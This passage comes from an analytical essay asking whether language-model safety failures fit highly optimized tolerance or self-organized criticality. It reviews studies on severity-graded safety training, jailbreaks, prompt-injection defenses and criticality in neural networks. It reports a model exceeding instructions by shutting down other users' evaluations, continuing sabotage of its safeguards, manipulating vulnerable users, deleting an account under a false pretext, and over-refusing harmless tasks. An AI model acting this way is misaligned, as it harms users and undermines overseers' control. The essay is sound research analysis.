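| Average at the expected frequencies | | 0.143 | | 0.149 |
| Average if all classes are equally frequent | | 0.454 | | 0.304 |

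The cautious design raises the average loss by about 4% and cuts the worst loss by 44%. It also does better when the frequencies change, which is consistent with the conjecture. A designer who penalized large losses even more heavily would arrive at a nearly equal split.

Developers can train language models in a similar way. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average score of a model's answers. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a risk-averse alternative that maximizes the average over only the worst fraction of answers, such as the worst tenth. A model that scores 9 on nine of ten answers and 0 on the tenth has a higher average than a model that always scores 7. But its worst tenth averages 0, so the second model does better on the risk-averse measure.

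*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied a method of this kind to GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small, old models, to reduce rare but highly toxic outputs. Its models did better than conventionally trained ones across all prompts, not just the toxic ones. If that holds for larger models, ordinary training has not reached the optimum, where more caution would lower average performance.

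### Grading answers by how harmful they are

OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether training affects the severity of failures. It compares two kinds of safety training. The older kind rewards a model for deciding correctly whether to answer or refuse, which depends largely on what the user seems to intend. OpenAI's o3, which had this training, refused an openly malicious request but fully answered an innocent-sounding one for the same dangerous details. Failures like this can be severe because once the model has decided to answer, nothing in this training encourages it to leave out dangerous details.

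The newer kind, safe-completion training, scores the answer itself. The reward is

r = h × s

where h is how helpful the answer is and s is how safe it is, both between 0 and 1. A full answer with a minor violation might score 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, while a safe answer that gives only general information might score 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. A severe violation scores zero however helpful it is. The penalty therefore grows with severity, much as it does for the cautious planter.

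Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data, and differed only in the kind of safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but also differed from o3 in many other ways. The researchers gave each model about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and collected four answers to each prompt. A reasoning model graded the harm of each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, taking into account how bad the harm could be and how likely it was.

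In both pairs, the unsafe answers from the safe-completion model were generally less harmful. The difference was large on a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, where 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages are shares of unsafe answers, so by themselves they bear only on the second claim. But GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe answers to these prompts, so it gave at least 65% fewer moderately or highly harmful answers than o3.

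Human raters judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior without seeing OpenAI's policies. The worst failures declined by a larger proportion than failures in general. Clearly unsafe answers, the lowest of four ratings, were 33% less common from the safe-completion model in the controlled pair and 50% less common from GPT-5 than from o3. The share of answers in the two lowest ratings combined fell from 13% to 10% in the controlled pair and from 15% to 10% between o3 and GPT-5.

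The controlled safe-completion model failed slightly more often than its refusal-trained counterpart on openly malicious requests about illicit behavior, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor. The cautious planter likewise accepts more small losses to avoid large ones. The planter gets less timber as a result, but safe-completion training had no comparable drawback. Raters found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of the controlled comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

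The study shows that models given equal amounts of safety training can fail with very different severity. If suppressing common failures unavoidably led to severe ones, changing the reward should have had much less effect. But neither pair includes a model without safety training, so the study can't show whether refusal training made failures worse.

### More capable models do more harm when they fail

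The severity of a failure also depends on how capable the model is. Early jailbreaks often made a model's answers less accurate, which limited the harm they could do, but this protection is disappearing. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported drops in accuracy of up to 92% on math problems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's performance on biology and other science tests by an average of 33.1%, but reduced the more capable Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%. Failures can therefore become more dangerous from one model to the next even if safety training hasn't changed.

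Agents show a similar pattern. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group in April 2026, its system card described the model as the company's best aligned so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest risk from misalignment. Reckless or destructive actions were rarer than with earlier models, but their consequences tended to be "more dramatic". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

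In this case, failures became rarer but more harmful, and the total risk rose. If a model fails half as often but each failure does three times as much harm, total harm rises by half. Anthropic attributes the increase to the model's greater abilities and wider use, not to a decline in its alignment. The system card compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but leads clients on more dangerous climbs.

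Mythos Preview's good behavior may have contributed to the risk. Because the model seemed unusually reliable, Anthropic's staff gave it more access and often supervised it less closely. A model that fails less often can therefore end up in positions where its failures do more damage. Successful safety training can increase the danger in this way, but this differs from HOT because the weakness comes from how people respond to the system's success rather than from the design of the optimized system.

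Comparing versions of the same model gives a better idea of what the training did. Anthropic's staff observed a few dozen significant incidents, including one in which the model was told to stop a single evaluation but shut down other users' evaluations as well. Nearly all of them, including all of the most severe, involved versions from before some of the most effective changes to training. If further safety training made failures worse, the later versions should have had the more serious incidents. However, differences in how much staff used each version could also have affected the count.

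One result looks more like HOT, because Mythos Preview behaved better than earlier models in most tests but worse in an unusual situation. Outside evaluators gave it transcripts in which it appeared to have already started sabotaging its safeguards, and it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage. But the models also differed in ability, so safety training may not have been the cause.

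### Learning to exploit vulnerable users

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) studied what happens when later training rewards harmful behavior. They used reinforcement learning to train 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on conversations with simulated users. Half of these users were easy to exploit because they rated answers highly if they endorsed a harmful plan or agreed with the user's politics. The other half preferred sound advice or balanced answers.

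A separate judge model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how strongly it exploited the user, so the experiment measured degrees of harm instead of just counting failures. For each model, the researchers recorded the largest gap in average score between the two kinds of user. The table shows how this gap correlated with model size. A correlation of 1 would mean that every larger model exploited vulnerable users more than every smaller one, and −1 would mean the reverse.

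| Setting | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 |
| General chatbot giving advice on harmful plans | +0.81 |
| General chatbot discussing politics | +0.72 |

Larger models were safer as therapists but more harmful as general assistants. When Eshuijs and colleagues told the general advice chatbot that it was a therapist, the positive correlation between model size and harm disappeared. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit reason for caution, but they are also better at noticing from a user's style what the user wants to hear.

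A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model behaved in a way that resembles HOT. In the therapy setting, it resisted exploiting vulnerable users for the first half of its training. Then its score rose sharply, and it finished worse than two smaller models from the same family. Eshuijs and colleagues suggest that safety training at first prevented harmful answers from appearing, so the reward had nothing to reinforce. Once some appeared, the model's greater ability made it better at exploiting users.

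To blame safety training for the worse outcome, however, one would have to compare the model with a version of itself that lacked this training. The researchers made this comparison for two larger models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, in the therapy setting. The base models exploited vulnerable users about as much as the smallest chat models did, while chat models of the same size did so little or not at all. Safety training therefore appears to have made the harm less severe, even under pressure that it probably wasn't designed for. (The chat models had also received instruction training, which may account for some of the difference.)

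### Whether defensive training made agents less safe

The most direct claim that training a model to resist attacks can make it less safe comes from *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, a position paper Li and Zhao published in June 2026. In their main example, somebody asks an agent to delete a user's account on the pretext of testing the software. The original model refuses, but the trained one deletes the account. They write that the trained model complies with 78% of such attacks.

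The evidence comes from an earlier study by the same researchers, *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026). The models in that study had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before they were trained further to resist prompt injections hidden in material that an agent reads. The table shows the share of attacks that two models refused before and after training with each of two published defenses, StruQ and SecAlign.

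| Model | Before | After StruQ | After SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 82.7% | 37.4% | 26.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.8% | 18.0% | 6.6% |

The Llama results look at first like some of the strongest evidence for HOT. Such defenses reject more than 90% of attacks in standard tests, but here they seem to have made the model much more vulnerable to attacks without the usual warning signs. The mixed Mistral results would also fit HOT, because Mistral had little general protection to lose.

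But these figures are an unreliable measure of overall safety because of how Li and Zhao chose the attacks. Of the 289 attacks, they included 160 because an original model had refused them and a defended model had complied, and the other 129 because they had succeeded against several defended models. The original Llama model refused 131 more attacks than the StruQ version and 162 more than the SecAlign version, so the way they selected those 160 attacks could account for nearly all of both differences. Li and Zhao acknowledge that they designed the set to reveal kinds of failure, not to estimate how well the defenses work in general.

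A test of Meta's version of SecAlign used a broader set of 1,000 prompts, half of them attacks. The original Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.6% of the attacks, and the defended model refused 68.0%. But the attacks were in ordinary user messages, and Meta's defense relies on developers to mark untrusted material. When the attacks were marked, the defended model refused 79.6%, the same as the original. Li and Zhao object that developers often can't tell in advance which material to mark.

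The defended models also became much worse at ordinary work. After StruQ or SecAlign training, the Llama and Mistral models failed at the first step of 46% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 2% to 3% before. Li and Zhao think the models learned to react to words such as "ignore" and "override" instead of recognizing malicious intent. This explains why they refused harmless requests and missed disguised attacks. These errors mostly reflect incomplete generalization, though crude training may also have damaged some of the original models' judgment.

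*Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) also reports that several defense strategies backfired, making an agent more susceptible to hidden instructions. Together with Li and Zhao's results, this makes it plausible that a badly designed defense can increase the number of successful attacks. Neither study measured whether the successful attacks did more harm.

### Comparing severity with and without safety training

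Nobody appears to have published a study that directly compares the severity of a model's harmful answers before and after ordinary safety training. Apart from the two base models that Eshuijs and colleagues tested, the closest evidence comes from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that never learned to refuse harmful requests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that this version and the safety-trained one developed similar degrees of emergent misalignment after being fine-tuned on incorrect answers. If safety training had left GPT-4o fragile in the way HOT describes, the safety-trained version should have deteriorated more. But the experiment measured how much of the models' behavior was misaligned, not how much harm each failure could do.

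A better test would need a model that never learned to refuse, a safety-trained counterpart and a scale for grading harm, and OpenAI already has all three. Researchers could give both models the same requests and count the severe answers per thousand requests. The model trained to answer everything would almost certainly give many more severe answers to direct requests. Unfamiliar requests and long tasks with real tools would be more informative, because HOT predicts that the safety-trained model could do worse on them.

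## Whether self-organized criticality explains the failures better

Self-organized criticality (SOC) has explained little so far, mainly because a model's weak points depend heavily on its training data. The comparisons behind this judgment were based on a critical state in the model's refusals, but that state could instead lie in the network's underlying computation, or in the cycle in which developers release models, attackers break them and developers repair them.

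Either version has to meet three requirements: the system must return to its critical state without anyone tuning it, pressure must build up slowly and release quickly, and the pattern of failures must not depend on details of the design. Marković and Gros explain the last requirement by long-range correlations: near a critical point, distant parts of the system influence one another, so the exact form of the local interactions stops mattering.

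### Critical behavior in neural networks

The best argument for the first version is that criticality may be useful. If signals fade as they pass through a network, the output can't reflect the input, and if they grow without limit, they swamp everything else. Successful training might therefore push a network toward the boundary between fading and runaway growth. A small change in the input could then have an effect of any size, and developers could not remove this sensitivity without making the model less capable. That would explain why changing the tense of a request can undo a refusal.

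Researchers commonly measure how close a network is to this boundary in two ways. The branching parameter m is the average number of units that each active unit sets off. When m is below 1, a cascade started by one unit reaches 1/(1 − m) units on average, or 10 at m = 0.9 and 100 at m = 0.99. At m = 1, cascades of every size occur, and researchers call them avalanches, as in the sandpile. The Lyapunov exponent λ measures how fast a small disturbance grows from layer to layer. After L layers, the disturbance is about e^(λL) times its original size, so in a 50-layer network an exponent of 0.1 magnifies it 148 times and an exponent of zero leaves it unchanged.

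*Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025) reports similar measurements of 80 image classifiers released over about a decade. The more accurate models were closer to criticality, although all of them were on the side where disturbances grow. Measures of criticality explained 32% to 50% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 7% to 20% for measures of size. When developers retrained existing designs with a better recipe, most of the networks became more accurate and moved closer to criticality.

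This is good evidence that criticality helps image classifiers, but it doesn't show self-organization. The networks approached the boundary because engineers kept the designs and recipes that worked best. If a critical state results from selection for performance, it arises in a way closer to HOT than to the sandpile model.

Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, applied stricter tests. They sent about four million random inputs that produced avalanches through untrained networks 3,000 layers deep. An avalanche lasted for as many layers as the signal stayed stronger than it had been at the input. Its size was the total excess over that level. Both sizes and durations followed power laws, which many processes can produce. At a true critical point, however, the exponents must also be related. If sizes have exponent τₛ, durations have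 exponent τ_d and the average size grows as duration to the power γ, then

γ = (τ_d − 1) / (τₛ − 1)

The right-hand side came to 1.59 in the widest networks, and the measured γ was 1.53. Avalanches of different durations also had the same shape after rescaling, as the theory requires.

The researchers made these networks critical by setting the spread of the random weights close to the known critical value, then adjusting it until the power laws were as straight as possible. They also found that inputs of realistic strength push a network away from the exact critical point, and they don't generally expect trained networks to stay near it.

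The study closest to language modeling also gives SOC little support. Ren and Feng (2026), in *Towards Critical Branching Mechanism in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The smallest networks, with eight hidden units, came near criticality, with m close to 0.9, around the point in training where they performed best. Larger networks, with up to 128 units, stayed clearly below criticality. If that trend continued, modern language models would be far from critical, but it may not continue because their architecture is different.

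Ren and Feng had to choose how active a unit must be to count as part of an avalanche. The exponent changed substantially with this threshold, although in the standard theory it should be 3/2 at any threshold. They also showed that a mixture of subcritical processes can produce the long-lasting correlations that researchers often take as a sign of criticality.

### Power laws without a critical point

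Language itself produces power laws. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, generated text from an artificial grammar in which a top-level symbol branches into lower-level symbols and eventually into words. They calculated the probability of each next word exactly, so no neural network or training could affect the result. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, and measured how much information one word carries about another some distance away.

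This dependence fell roughly as a power of distance at every temperature they tested. A tree with two branches at each node shows why. Words whose nearest common ancestor is h levels up are about 2^h words apart. If each extra level cuts the dependence to a quarter, it falls as 4^(−h), which equals 1/r² at a distance of r = 2^h words. An exponential decline with tree levels therefore becomes a power law in word distance.

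Other researchers have reported critical temperatures in text from trained models. Kühn and Rosenow cite studies of GPT-2 and Pythia, and *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model* (2025) describes a similar transition. Results from the artificial grammar can't rule out those findings, since trained models may behave differently. But even if trained models do have a critical temperature, it would not be self-organized, because whoever runs the model sets the temperature.

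### A rule that makes networks return to criticality

In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks* (August 2026), Vock and Meisel demonstrated the restoring tendency that the earlier studies lacked. Their networks had nine hidden layers and received images of handwritten digits. Each neuron adjusted some of its incoming connections based only on its own activity. It strengthened them if its output varied too little from image to image and weakened them if its output varied too much.

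The researchers started some networks with connections so weak that signals vanished within a few layers, and others with connections so strong that signals grew at every layer. All of them settled into the same state, with activity preserved from input to output and a Lyapunov exponent near zero. The networks self-organized in the same sense as the sandpile, but part of the result is unsurprising. The rule defines "too little" and "too much" activity by the average activity of the input images, so it pushes every layer toward that level. The exponent's approach to zero is more informative because no neuron measured the exponent.

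But when the same networks also had to learn to recognize the digits, gradient descent, the standard training method, steadily moved them away from criticality when used alone. Applying the local rule after each training step kept them near criticality, but the stronger the rule's effect, the less accurate the networks became. Updates from gradient descent and the local rule tended to push the weights in somewhat opposite directions.

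Developers train language models by gradient descent, without a rule like this. If large models behave like these small classifiers, their training has no tendency to restore criticality and may work against it. Vock and Meisel's 2025 study improved accuracy by holding networks near the critical point, but a designer had to choose that target and build it into the training objective, which measured the whole network's distance from that point.

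### The claim about a language model

*PLDR-LLMs Reason at Self-Organized Criticality* (Gokden, 2026) makes the most direct claim about language models. PLDR-LLMs replace part of the standard attention mechanism with a more complicated component that learns power-law relations. Gokden trained ten small versions, each with about 110 million parameters, and varied the maximum learning rate (the size of the training steps) and the number of steps to reach it.

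Five of these versions, which Gokden calls near-critical, produced grammatical text and averaged 39.1% to 40.2% on standard tests. Two "sub-critical" versions fitted their training data better but generated strings of unrelated words and scored about 36%. The other three had sudden spikes in their training loss and scored between 36% and 38%. GPT-Neo-125M, a conventional model of similar size, scored 40.0%.

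Gokden measures criticality by how much certain internal quantities change between repeated runs on the same prompts. In the near-critical versions, they hardly changed. This stability clearly separates the models that worked from those that didn't, but it is weak evidence of a critical state, because critical systems are unusually sensitive to disturbances and these quantities barely respond to the input. Gokden infers long-range correlations from their stability and does not report avalanche statistics.

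The models also reached the supposed critical state only when Gokden chose suitable combinations of learning rate and warm-up. Reaching it therefore took tuning, even if training then keeps the model there. The internal quantities belong to the unusual attention mechanism, so researchers can't measure them in the same way in an ordinary language model.

### From a network's computation to its refusals

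None of these studies of criticality measured refusals or harmful answers. Biroli did measure harmful answers, but explained their long tail by differences in how hard requests are to jailbreak, without a critical state. *Blink of an eye* (2025) applies the word "critical" to jailbreaks in another sense, describing short "critical windows" during generation in which an answer commits to one course. The first few tokens, where a model starts to refuse or comply, are one example. Such a window is a moment in a single answer, not a state that a system returns to. Developers can reduce its effect by training a model on examples in which it corrects itself partway through.

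Even if a large language model turned out to be critical, we could infer little about its safety from that. The branching parameter and the Lyapunov exponent measure how large a disturbance becomes, whereas refusal depends on particular directions in the model's internal activity. A small disturbance along one of those directions can switch refusal off, while a much larger one in another direction may leave it intact. Two models could therefore be equally close to criticality but refuse very different shares of harmful requests.

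SOC also doesn't explain why particular training data should matter, yet adding a few refusals to the training data removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's weakness to past-tense requests. If the model were sensitive to small changes in general, this one weakness should have been harder to fix on its own.

A direct test would measure the Lyapunov exponent of several equally capable language models before and after safety training, then check whether it predicts how often rewording a refused request gets the model to comply. The models would have to be equally capable because criticality and capability seem to be correlated. If the exponent didn't predict compliance, this version of SOC would explain little about the failures.

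### Attack and repair as a sandpile

In the second version of SOC, developers keep adding abilities, tools and users, and each addition may create undiscovered weaknesses, which accumulate like grains of sand on a pile. Occasionally somebody discovers a new kind of attack, and many models fail at once, on many requests. Developers then repair the damage, and the buildup starts again. This version doesn't depend on what happens inside a network.

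This system could plausibly have a restoring tendency. When models seem secure, developers have reason to reduce over-refusal and give them more access, as Anthropic's staff did with Claude Mythos Preview. After a serious failure, developers tighten their defenses. But such feedback alone doesn't make a system critical. A thermostat returns a room to a set temperature without producing avalanches. For SOC, the feedback would have to bring the system to the point where one failure leads, on average, to one more.

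Researchers could in principle estimate this number, the equivalent of the branching parameter, by counting how many further successful attacks each new jailbreak inspires. They would also need several years of records on jailbreak waves, including when each wave began, how many models and requests it affected, how much effort the original discovery took, and when repairs ended it. SOC predicts that wave sizes follow a power law, that a wave's size is unrelated to the effort behind its trigger, and that the distribution stays the same after developers change their defenses. The relation between size and duration that Ghavasieh and colleagues tested could be a further check.

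The record would have to be long enough to cover a wide range of wave sizes. Marković and Gros warn that over a limited range, other heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal, can look just like a power law. If the share of waves at least s times as large as the smallest is 1/s, a list of 100 waves would contain only about one that was at least 100 times as large as the smallest, and covering a thousandfold range would take about 1,000 waves.

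Nobody appears to have collected such a record. The nearest sources each cover a different part of the problem:

- *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) used votes on a website for sharing jailbreaks to follow their popularity through 2023. Individual jailbreaks rose and came to dominate for a while, as waves would. But the daily samples come from a simulation of how users choose between jailbreaks, so they don't show how many people used each one or how much harm it did.
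- *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested known attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Nearly all of them became less effective against GPT-3.5 after one turning point in February, while results for GPT-4 were steadier. So repairs can also arrive in sudden steps that affect many attacks together.
- *RiskNet* (2026) grouped news reports into 54,386 incidents involving AI. The number of reports per incident has a tail close to a power law, with an exponent of about 2.53. This measures how much attention an incident received, and the press may cover a minor but entertaining failure far more than a serious one.
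- *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) compares two public databases, of which one listed 1,460 incidents and the other 9,218. The difference partly reflects how each database is built, and both miss many harms that nobody reports.

The requirement of slow buildup and fast release is easier to assess, and the cycle doesn't clearly meet it. In the sandpile model, no sand is added during an avalanche, but developers keep releasing models during a wave of jailbreaks, and attackers keep looking for new ones. Repair can also be fast. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a system that patches newly discovered weaknesses every 24 hours, so someone with a powerful jailbreak might get only a few answers before it stops working. Patching this quickly would stop avalanches before they reached the largest sizes.

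When pressure and release happen at similar speeds, a system can still have heavy-tailed failures without being critical. Marković and Gros describe a separate class of models that behave this way, including the coherent noise model. So even if the sizes of jailbreak waves convincingly followed a power law, these models would remain a serious alternative to SOC.

Design probably matters too, since AISI found that a system's robustness depends mostly on developers' efforts. SOC's supporters could reply that better defenses only delay the next wave of failures without changing the distribution of their sizes, just as stickier sand makes a steeper pile that still has avalanches. The available data can't rule that out.

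### Whether both theories could be right

HOT and SOC conflict if they describe the same thing at the same level, because the structure that causes large failures under HOT is irrelevant under SOC. But they could apply at different levels. Each developer's choices might determine which requests a model handles badly, while interactions among many developers and attackers might determine when a weakness is discovered and how far it spreads.

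If so, someone who knew a model's training well could predict the subject of the next big wave of jailbreaks but not its date or size. However, the combination doesn't require HOT, because incomplete generalization would also leave gaps for attackers to find.

Robust-yet-fragile behavior may not be unique to HOT either. In *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, Liu and Wang (2025) found that the correlations between neurons in a small digit classifier formed a network with a few highly connected hubs, which they call "quasi-critical". They argue from the network's structure, without having attacked it, that networks like this withstand random damage but are vulnerable to attacks on the hubs. If they are right, finding that a language model is robust to common disturbances and fragile to targeted ones would not be enough to choose HOT over a theory based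 on criticality.
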